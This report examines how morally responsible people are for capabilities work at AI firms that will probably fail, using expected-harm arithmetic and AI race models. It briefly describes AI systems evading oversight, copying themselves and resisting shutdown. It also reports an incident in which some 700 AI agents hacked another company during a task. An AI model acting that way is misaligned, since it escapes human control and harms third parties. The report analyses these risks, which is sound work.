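# Moral responsibility for risky capabilities work at AI firms that may fail

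## AI firms that may fail, and the question they raise

A growing number of private companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some also want to build superintelligence, which would surpass people across a broad range of tasks. Many who work at these companies think such a system could cause human extinction or a comparable, lasting disaster. Most of these companies will probably never build one. A person who works for or invests in one of them therefore contributes to a danger that may never arise, and it is not obvious how responsible that person is for it.

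Capabilities work is research, engineering or support whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful. It includes inventing a training method that gets more out of the same data, and also keeping the computers running while someone else tries that method. Alignment research aims instead to make a system's actions match what people intend. The two overlap in practice, and which kind a project is depends on its effect, not on how the firm describes it.

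### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad fears about AI. The first is that people could use powerful AI to make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. The second is that people could lose control of an AI whose goals differed from its makers', if it learned to evade oversight, copy itself and resist shutdown. Loss of control is more worrying when AI helps build its own successors, because the systems might then improve faster than anyone could check them.

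Some of this has begun to look less hypothetical. In the summer of 2026, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked into another company while solving a problem, though nobody was trying to cause harm.

That September Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and accused the leading AI firms of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In November Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, put at "maybe 20 percent" the chance that within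 a single year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally.

These figures are hard to compare. Hubinger's figure is the chance of extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025), which could include outcomes well short of extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about the next five years. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities if nobody adds new safeguards, but the threshold for "catastrophic" was about a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. The same study cites an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose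 own estimate is 10% to 20%, says that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess. The estimates are good evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, but poor evidence of how large it is.

Many researchers worry more about other things. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 of them an open question about the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use, misinformation or lost jobs, and 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. These results are evidence, though limited, against the impression that the whole field expects doom. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry most about misinformation, and the answers date from the summer of 2024, before the agents and incidents of 2026. Optimists also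 argue that people, companies and governments tend to notice problems and fix them as they emerge, and that even a very capable AI would need people to build and run things for it in the physical world.

### The firms in question

On most accounts, the worst outcomes come from a system that nobody has built yet, so it matters which firms might build it. Many of the newest are neolabs, which are young, privately funded AI research companies that put long-term research before products. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites figures that The Economist had reported by October 2026. Founders had started 29 neolabs in two years and raised a combined $23 billion. About a third had a commercial offering, and only slightly more than half had published any code. The count depends on the definition and the period. The venture-capital firm Radical Ventures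 counts more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion over three years.

Investors often fund AI firms very early. Ben Spector, a doctoral student at Stanford, approached investors in late 2025 with a new idea for training AI models but no product in mind and no near-term plan to make money. In January 2026 his lab, Flapping Airplanes, which had 11 employees, raised $180 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried.

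Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the clearest case of a firm that depends entirely on one distant goal. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. On its website, SSI says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while making sure that safety stays ahead, and it regards this capabilities work as part of solving the safety problem.

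SSI raised its first $1 billion within four months and later reached a valuation of $32 billion. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia invested another $5 billion, bringing SSI's total funding to about $8 billion by The Economist's figures. Dina (2026) noted in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI had no product or revenue at that point. It had also released no notable models or research papers. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close.

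Sutskever has been candid about SSI's odds of success. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in November 2025 what SSI would do differently from other firms, he replied that there were some promising ideas to investigate, and that "it's an attempt". He did not say whether the ideas would turn out to be correct, only that the company was doing research and had made good progress. By the time of the Nvidia deal, SSI was more confident and described its research as "worth scaling", a much weaker claim than promising a breakthrough.

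Most outside estimates of the neolabs' chances are low. Ashu Garg, a partner at the investment firm Foundation Capital, told the Journal that the "vast majority" would never cross the technical gap they face and would end up with something only incrementally better than what exists. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts when each of six well-funded labs will first have a frontier model, roughly one of the five best of its day. SSI has the earliest median date, April 2031, with a range from November 2027 to July 2039. Three of the others have medians between 2036 and 2039. A frontier model is also a much lower bar than superintelligence, which FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to reach first because they have far more money and computing power than any neolab. Staffing is another weakness. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief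 Mira Murati co-founded, lost four co-founders within a year, the latest in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

Investors and safety researchers use "success" and "failure" differently. In this report, a firm succeeds if it builds the kind of system it set out to build, whether or not it makes money. It fails if it does not build that system, whatever else it produces. A firm can therefore fail in this sense and still do well commercially. FutureSearch, for example, thinks Thinking Machines is the lab most likely to become a great business without ever reaching the frontier.

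The large firms may fail too. In January 2026 the Journal reported that many leading researchers thought models like ChatGPT and Claude had hit a dead end, a view the companies dispute. Sutskever also expects the large firms' current approach to stall, though perhaps with enormous revenues. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Later events have weakened these predictions. By September 2026 Axios had described a year of leaps in autonomy, hacking ability and AI's capacity to speed up AI research. Governments might still stop the large firms even if technical limits do not. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, has introduced a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules. But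 the premise that the firm will probably fail is much weaker for someone joining Anthropic than for someone joining a neolab with a dozen staff.

### The excuse and its opposite

Suppose SSI offers an engineer a job with interesting work and excellent colleagues. The engineer believes that superintelligence might kill everyone if anyone built it soon, but also that SSI will almost certainly not build it. The engineer may be tempted to conclude that joining does no harm because SSI will probably fail. An investor with the same beliefs can reason the same way about funding the company.

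If the harm depends on the firm's success, a low chance of success does make the expected harm smaller. But an engineer who uses likely failure as an excuse treats a low chance as no chance, and assumes that a firm that fails does nothing dangerous along the way, when its ideas and people may well end up elsewhere. The excuse also fits the job badly, because SSI would be hiring the engineer to make failure less likely.

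People in the industry who think the danger is imaginary don't need the excuse. Those who think SSI's success would be the best thing that could happen, as its founders presumably do, should find its likely failure disappointing, and perhaps a reason to work elsewhere. Others accept that the danger is real but defend the work on different grounds, for instance that powerful AI is coming anyway and careful people should be among those who build it. The excuse matters most to people who think success would be dangerous but still want to take part.

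The opposite claim is that any contribution to such work is wrong, whatever the odds. Coxon's charge of gambling with lives leans this way. So does Wilkins (2026), who asks in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* why people with Christiano's beliefs are not "ripping the wires out of the walls" of their own companies. The reason behind the claim is that everyone else would bear the risk without having agreed to it. Axios compares the situation to Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

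That comparison supports only part of the claim, though. A one in ten risk of a crash is intolerable, but people board planes every day at a far lower risk, and most think the airlines do nothing wrong in flying them, so the size of the risk seems to matter. The "any contribution" part of the claim is just as hard to defend. Christiano joined OpenAI's safety committee as well as its board, and a strict version of the claim has to count that work as a contribution or explain why it is exempt.

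### Expected harm, wrongness and blame

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions: how much harm an act can be expected to do, whether the act is wrong, and how much blame the person deserves for it. The example of a garden bonfire shows how these questions differ.

A woman wants to burn a heap of branches on a windy afternoon. There is a 1% chance that the fire spreads and does $200,000 of damage to her neighbour's house, a 10% chance that it only scorches the fence, doing $500 of damage, and an 89% chance that it does no damage. The *expected harm* is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Here it is $2,000 for the house plus $50 for the fence, or $2,050. This is the average damage over a great many such fires, though no single fire would do exactly that much, and it stays the same whether or not this one burns the house.

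Suppose that if she leaves the heap alone, her brother will burn it in the evening, after the wind has dropped, with a 0.2% chance of the house fire and a 2% chance of the scorched fence. What would have happened without her is the *baseline*, and its expected harm is $410. The *counterfactual effect* of her lighting the fire is the difference between what happens and the baseline, an expected $1,640 of extra harm. If her brother had been about to light the heap at the same hour in the same wind, the difference would be zero. If he had been about to pour petrol on it first, her bonfire would have made the neighbour safer.

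The arithmetic does not settle whether she acts wrongly. Someone who judges acts purely by their expected consequences will weigh the $1,640 against whatever she gains by burning the heap now. Someone else will hold that the neighbour has a claim against anyone who exposes the house to that risk without asking. On this second view, it hardly helps her case that the brother would have done the same, or that the house survives.

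How much blame the woman deserves depends more on what she believed and intended than on how dangerous the fire was. If a reliable forecast had predicted still air, she may deserve very little blame even if what she did was dangerous. If she hoped the house would burn, she deserves a good deal of blame, even if the branches were too damp to catch and the expected harm was close to zero.

The word "responsibility" can blur these distinctions because it can also mean a duty to act. Saeri and colleagues define it by who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. Their panel assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as regulators. An engineer at such a developer may therefore have a duty to reduce a risk long before doing anything blameworthy.

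The engineer with the offer from SSI could reasonably conclude that the expected harm of joining is small but above zero, that joining is still wrong because of who bears the risk, and that a colleague who joined sincerely believing safety would stay ahead deserves little blame. These conclusions answer separate questions about harm, wrongness and blame. Someone who relies on the excuse starts from a rough guess about expected harm and treats the other two questions as settled, while someone who takes the opposite view starts by judging the work wrong and never considers how large the harm is likely to be.

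## What harm a firm can do even when it fails

To estimate the expected harm of joining SSI, the engineer first needs a list of what might happen. "It works or it doesn't" is too short a list, because firms fail in very different ways. Four outcomes cover most of the ground:

- SSI closes and leaves nothing that anyone else uses.
- SSI never builds superintelligence, but some of its ideas or staff go to a firm that gets further.
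- SSI loses the race to superintelligence, and the winner has moved faster or taken less care because SSI was competing.
- SSI builds superintelligence.

Few well-funded neolabs are likely to leave nothing behind, because their staff are the people larger firms most want to hire. A firm can also push a rival to hurry and then lose its staff to that rival, so anyone assigning probabilities to the outcomes risks counting the same harm twice. Not everyone would consider success the worst of the four outcomes.

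An effect of a firm's work on other firms is a *spillover*. It can travel through ideas, staff, money or competition.

### Ideas and models

How much a failed firm leaves behind depends partly on why it failed. If SSI's central idea is wrong, it leaves little except the knowledge that the idea doesn't work. If the idea is right but SSI runs out of money or computing power, a firm with plenty of both, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, can develop it.

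Some research is more useful to a successor than others. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a careers organisation's guide, ranks scaling up large models as the work that most hastens transformative AI. Better architectures, algorithms and data may also matter a good deal, while fine-tuning and applications matter less. The ranking dates from an August 2024 update and may be out of date.

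Neolabs often work on new algorithms. Flapping Airplanes wants to train models on less data, and the Stanford computer scientist Stefano Ermon has raised $50 million for Inception, a neolab that applies diffusion models, best known for generating images, to text and code, according to Mint. A way to learn more from the same data would probably be worth more to OpenAI than to a small neolab.

A firm's ideas spread most easily when it publishes them. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances capabilities, and 11 replied. One told readers to avoid any firm that publishes advances, releases its models or shows off exciting results: "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." Another thought that publishing work on the main bottlenecks to AGI was probably harmful on balance, "but not obviously so", and added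 that some advances are hard to build on because they suit only today's hardware or models.

Releasing a model's weights gives others more than publishing a paper does. The weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model or train it further. Reflection AI, for instance, raised $2 billion to build an open-source model. If a firm like that closes, people can still use the models it has released.

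Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about openness, but only for the extreme case in which every lab publishes every finding immediately. No lab can then get ahead of the others, so none gains by hurrying, and each bears the full danger that its own research adds. In Gan's model, the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But if a neolab publishes while OpenAI and Google keep their findings private, it gives them its ideas without removing any of their reasons to race.

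SSI has been secretive so far, which limits this spillover while the secrecy lasts. One 80,000 Hours respondent thinks capabilities work should be done in private, if at all, and warns that teams promising secrecy "when it matters" tend to publish "a trail of breadcrumbs" first.

### Staff and sales

Secrecy is less effective at containing what employees know. In March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired several staff of Inflection, a developer of AI models and chatbots. According to the *Summary of phase 1 decision* by the CMA, the UK's competition regulator, Microsoft hired almost the whole team, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also took a non-exclusive licence to use Inflection's technology.

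Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept that year, and Google with Character.AI. According to National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust*, the large company in such a deal hires the startup's leaders and key researchers, pays the startup a substantial fee and often licenses its technology, while the startup remains legally independent. Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector* describes what is left as "effectively a shell company".

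The CMA treated the Inflection deal as a merger although Microsoft had not bought the company. TechRepublic's *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI’s Partnership a Merger* quotes its reasoning that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete without the people who develop it, so a team with the right know-how can be worth acquiring on its own. The CMA then cleared the deal, partly because Inflection's products put no significant competitive pressure on other firms, according to CRA's *CMA clear Microsoft’s hiring of former Inflection employees after phase 1 review*. So Microsoft wanted the staff even though the firm was a weak competitor. It is harder to know how much they have added to Microsoft's AI, because the CMA was studying competition and not technical progress.

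More people have since changed firms. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* reports that Daniel Gross, one of SSI's three founders, left for Meta in June 2025 after Meta failed to buy SSI. Meta also failed to buy Thinking Machines Lab, and one of that lab's founders, Andrew Tulloch, returned to Meta in October 2025. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that Tulloch then delayed leaving Meta until it had launched a new family of open-source models and its assistant, Muse.

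Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned from Thinking Machines to OpenAI in January 2026, according to Sharma's *OpenAI Draws Founders Back as Murati Lab Struggles to Hold Talent*. By August Metz had moved to Meta, as first reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, became a co-lead of Google's Gemini models and then left for OpenAI, as reported that June in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026).

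These moves are limited evidence of spillover from Thinking Machines. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had all worked at OpenAI before and probably brought much of their knowledge with them, so the spillover is only what they learned at Thinking Machines. A graduate whom a neolab trains from scratch may add more to the field than a famous founder who goes back to an old employer. The engineer with the SSI offer would also contribute to spillover if SSI closes, by taking what they learned there to their next job.

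### Money, newcomers and pressure on rivals

A firm whose research fails can still enlarge the field. Flapping Airplanes deliberately recruits young people who would otherwise have started a doctorate or joined a quantitative trading firm, and if the lab folds, many of them will presumably stay in AI. Ermon told the Journal that turnover among academics was the highest in a decade at Stanford, and said of starting a company, "It's now or never." One respondent to 80,000 Hours thought that raising money for an AI lab or creating hype about its results was likely to be bad unless the person really backed the lab, because such jobs can affect the pace of the whole field so much.

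Competition can also make AI development less safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how, when one company cuts spending on safety, security and impact evaluation to develop faster, rivals who fear losing the lead have a reason to do the same. The cuts can continue until winning is barely worth it. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't usually compete this way. According to the paper, this is because regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of an unsafe product. If that is right, the damage a new AI firm does by competing depends partly on the rules it operates under.

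### How a losing team can raise the risk

In the simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions have no direct effect because the model assumes that the first AI determines the outcome.

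Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

Suppose first that no team knows any capabilities, even its own. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if it would have won anyway, ε/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

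$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or complete safety if that figure is above 1. As the field grows, the cost of a small cut falls, because each team is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter. The extra chance of winning from that cut stays the same. So every team takes less care.

Now suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities. The most capable team wins, and its safety level, *s*, depends on Δ, its lead over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's. Winning that way would be worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and losing would be worth (1 − *e*)*s*. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose, up to complete safety, without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake.

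A firm that fails can still do harm by shrinking the leader's lead. Suppose *e* = 1 and the leader is 0.8 ahead of its nearest rival. Its safety level is then 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. If a new firm enters 0.3 behind the leader, the leader's safety level drops to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. The new firm loses and never builds anything, but it has added 50 percentage points to the risk. Had it entered 0.9 behind, it would have changed nothing, because the leader's safety level would still have depended on its lead over the old runner-up. In this version of the model, a new firm raises the risk only if it gets closer to the leader than the existing rivals are.

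The more surprising result is that information usually makes things worse. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble on safety, and teams that discover they are nearly tied cut their precautions sharply. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. With the importance of capability (μ) at 6 and enmity (*e*) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers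 the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

Nobody knows what μ or *e* would be for real firms, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also allows only one choice of safety level and one winner.

### Models that qualify or reverse these results

The result about information changes if the best team does not always win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck plays a part. The race is safer when each state knows both sides' figures than when it knows only its own, except where a small lead nearly decides the race. With full information, rivals often learn that they are far apart and compete less hard. The race also becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety matters relative to the winner's. A model in which the loser's safety matters may fit AI better, because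 a firm that never reaches the frontier can still cause an accident.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. If the risk of disaster is high enough, purely selfish firms can hold each other to a safe pace without government help. Hidden capabilities make this harder, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. If the same holds in a larger field, SSI's secrecy helps by keeping ideas from spreading, but it may also make other firms less willing to slow down.

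The effect of extra competitors is also in dispute. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) models a race in which each player chooses how loosely to restrict a technology, and the loosest choice sets the danger for everyone. A single developer is safer than two, but adding players beyond two reduces recklessness, provided that players care much less about winning than about avoiding catastrophe. The incentive to loosen restrictions a little is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five, because a small advantage is less likely to change who wins in a crowded field. In this model, a neolab joining two giants would make the race safer unless it was more reckless than both, since the most reckless player determines how much restraint can last.

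A year later Polborn, with Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda, published a model with the opposite result. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, they put a larger share into speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects reaching AGI to be bad on balance. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). Neolabs divide the industry's existing resources further, but they also bring in new money. In this model, extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many.

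In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe also rises with the number of racing labs. It is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. The 75% figure is an input that Gan takes from someone else's scenario. These figures assume that extra labs add danger only by making everyone race harder. If each lab instead carries a fixed danger of its own, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan worked out.

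Rivalry can even make firms hold back. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that some firms may delay entering to learn from their rivals' experiments. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competition between states. If the rivalry is moderate or the country that is behind is not very capable, that country does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

A little evidence from real people comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk to the player who chose it. Participants chose it more often after their opponent had done so and when they were behind, and less often when they were ahead. These findings come from exploratory analyses, and the players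 were risking their own winnings, not other people's lives. Still, the results suggest that a trailing firm may be the first to neglect safety, and that others may follow.

A close competitor can plausibly make the leader less careful, but the case that an additional competitor far behind does so is weak. For a neolab well behind the frontier, the ideas and staff it passes on probably matter more than the pressure it puts on OpenAI or Anthropic.

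### How a failing firm might help

If SSI's approach is a dead end, the researchers and chips it uses aren't making another firm's models more powerful. Mira Murati brought about 20 former OpenAI employees to Thinking Machines, according to Verdict, and some of them might otherwise have spent that time on OpenAI's next model. Diverting them for even a year could give safety researchers more time. But at least three of Thinking Machines' founders were back at OpenAI within a year of its launch, and other customers can use the computing power that a failed lab gives up. The argument is weaker still for Flapping Airplanes, which mostly avoids hiring the people that large labs compete for.

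Large firms may also waste the people they hire. Mondaq reports that Mark Meador, a US Federal Trade Commissioner, worries that companies hire talent to keep it from rivals rather than to use it. If so, an absorbed team would add less to AI progress than its price suggests. Shazeer's role on Gemini is evidence against this in at least one case.

Conspicuous failures could also discourage investors, though it would probably take several large collapses. The departures from Thinking Machines worried investors, and some began to question founders more closely about their motives. But Thinking Machines was seeking money at a possible $50 billion valuation around the same time, and Nvidia invested in SSI six months later.

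At best, a firm that fails at its main goal leaves useful safety work behind. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. But Anthropic was already a leading firm, and a neolab without a notable model is unlikely to have similar influence. It could still publish alignment research, though such research can also speed up capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, made models easier to control and arguably hastened progress across the field.

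A careful firm might improve the race just by taking part. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a firm that credibly commits to going slowly and safely leads its rivals to slow down too. But Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. SSI would be an odd example of such a firm, since its plan doesn't include going slowly.

Finally, some people doubt that faster progress is always worse. If research slows while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, AI may improve more abruptly later, when the systems are more dangerous and there is less time to adapt. If this argument is right, some of the spillovers above are less harmful, or even beneficial.

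### What to find out about a firm

An applicant or investor can learn a good deal about which outcomes are likely by asking about the firm's secrecy, its method and its likely buyer:

- What has the firm published so far, and who decides what it publishes next? A record of holding things back is better evidence than a promise to do so later.
- Will it release model weights? Nobody can recall them if the firm closes.
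- Does it share its safety research while keeping its training methods private?
- Does the method attack something that holds back every large lab, such as the data or computing power that training requires? Or is it useful only with the firm's own hardware or product?
- If the firm fails, will that more likely be because the idea was wrong or because the money ran out?
- How close to the frontier do the leading labs think it is?
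- Who has already tried to buy the firm or hire its founders, and where did the founders work before?
- Could that buyer put the method to use at once, and how careful has it been with its own models?
- Would the firm's safety commitments bind the buyer? If the buyer only hires the staff and licenses the technology, the commitments may stay behind with the shell company.

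## Calculating a firm's expected harm

A list of outcomes becomes useful for a decision once each one has a probability and an effect on the risk of catastrophe. The risk a firm adds is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the difference between the risk of catastrophe in that outcome and the risk in the baseline, the world without the firm:

$$\Delta R = \sum_i p_i\,(r_i - r_0)$$

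Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome *i*, $r_i$ is the risk of catastrophe if that outcome happens, and $r_0$ is the baseline risk. The probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting $r_0$ is the same step we used to compare the woman's bonfire with the one her brother would have lit anyway.

Because only the difference counts, someone who puts the baseline risk at 3% and someone who puts it at 30% can still agree on how much a particular firm adds. But the baseline limits that amount. If catastrophe were already 97% likely, no firm could add more than 3 percentage points. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) takes this idea further by treating a superintelligence as one more actor able to end civilisation, alongside thousands of molecular biologists who could supposedly do so already. If there are 3,000 such biologists, adding a superintelligence 100 times as dangerous as any one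 of them is like training 100 more, which raises the yearly risk by only about a thirtieth. This result depends almost entirely on the figure of 3,000, and the same subtraction gives a large increase if hardly anyone can end civilisation today.

### A worked example

Take an invented neolab called Oxbow, which is trying to build superintelligence. The numbers serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Outcome | Probability | Change in risk (points) | Contribution (points) |
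|---|---|---|---|
| Oxbow succeeds | 2% | +5 | 0.100 |
| Oxbow fails, with spillovers | 38% | +0.1 | 0.038 |
| Oxbow fails and leaves nothing | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.138 |

Oxbow raises the risk of catastrophe by 0.138 percentage points, or about 1 in 725. Among 725 worlds with an Oxbow, about one more would end in catastrophe, on average, than among 725 worlds without one.

Suppose an engineer with a job offer from Oxbow decides that the firm's chance of success is 0.2%. The chance of spillovers stays at 38%, and the chance of leaving nothing rises to 61.8%. Success now contributes 0.010 points and spillovers still contribute 0.038, so the total is 0.048 points, or about 1 in 2,080. The added risk is still about a third of its earlier value, even though the chance of success has fallen to a tenth. Even if Oxbow were certain to fail, it would still add 0.038 points.

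The 38% chance of spillovers should stay if the engineer lowered the odds only because Oxbow is short of chips. If Oxbow's central idea now looks wrong, 10% might be fairer, and the total would then be 0.020 points.

### A firm that is safer than its rivals

Many people who join a firm like Oxbow would reject the 5-point figure. They think that somebody will build superintelligence, that Oxbow would take more care than the others, and that its success would therefore make the world safer. Suppose they are right, and success lowers the risk by 3 points.

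At a 2% chance of success, Oxbow's success contributes −0.060 points and its spillovers +0.038, so on balance it reduces the risk by 0.022 points. At 0.2%, success contributes only −0.006, and Oxbow adds 0.032 points. The break-even chance is the one at which the two contributions cancel:

$$p = \frac{0.38 \times 0.1}{3} \approx 1.3\%$$

Below that, a firm that really is safer than its rivals still does more harm than good.

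A firm that justifies its work by the care it takes has a weaker case if it is likely to fail, because the good it might do depends on success, while much of the harm happens either way. An employee who says "we would do it safely, and besides, we'll probably fail" is therefore giving two defences that weaken each other.

Care can also reduce the harm Oxbow does if it fails. If Oxbow keeps its methods secret and its failure adds only 0.05 points, the break-even chance drops to about 0.6%. If its failure leaves behind enough good safety research to outweigh the harm, Oxbow reduces risk whatever its chance of success. But 3 points may overstate the value of its care, since Oxbow has to beat a less careful firm to superintelligence and stay careful while racing it. If its care is worth only 1 point, the break-even chance rises to 3.8%, which is a lot to expect of a neolab.

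### Estimating the chance of success

The chance of success and the 5 points of added risk have to refer to the same event. If Oxbow built superintelligence a year after OpenAI, it would still count as succeeding, but by then it might add very little risk. The 5 points make most sense if Oxbow builds superintelligence first or nearly first, so the calculation should use the chance of that happening.

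Estimates of a firm's chance of success usually start with a base rate, meaning how often similar firms have succeeded. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs, and none has built superintelligence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from few cases, adds one success and one failure to the record. With 40 firms, that gives 1 in 42, or 2.4%. This is little support for Oxbow's 2%, because with no successes on record, the estimate comes almost entirely from the success the rule adds, and most of these firms are too young to have succeeded or failed.

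A better check is that the chances of being first can't add up to more than 100%. If 40 neolabs each had a 2% chance, they would have 80% together, leaving 20% for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, every Chinese lab and the possibility that nobody ever builds superintelligence. FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to get there first. If the neolabs have a combined 5% chance, the average one has about 0.13%. SSI has raised roughly a fifth of the money that Radical Ventures counts, so if chances were proportional to money raised, SSI would have about 1%.

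Forecasts of when anyone will build such a system matter too, because a newcomer needs time to catch up. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of scientific progress. He could not rule out that it would arrive within nine months. TheZvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* puts the chance of an AI in 2027 that can fully automate AI research at under 50%, "but not so far under". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports a consensus, even among people who fear the most extreme risks, that these are more likely a few years away than a few months.

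Suppose there is a 30% chance that a rival finishes before Oxbow is ready to compete, and that otherwise Oxbow has a 3% chance of winning. Its overall chance is 0.7 × 3%, or 2.1%. An engineer who finds the shorter forecasts convincing might raise the 30% to 80%, which lowers Oxbow's overall chance to 0.6% and the added risk to 0.068 points, more than half of it from spillovers. Ideas may also matter more if they reach the leading labs during their last year of work rather than a decade earlier, so the 0.1 points for spillovers might need to go up.

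The leading firms may also be widening their lead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research. A neolab can buy access to Anthropic's public models, but METR saw three better ones that were internal. Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence for the 80% figure because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

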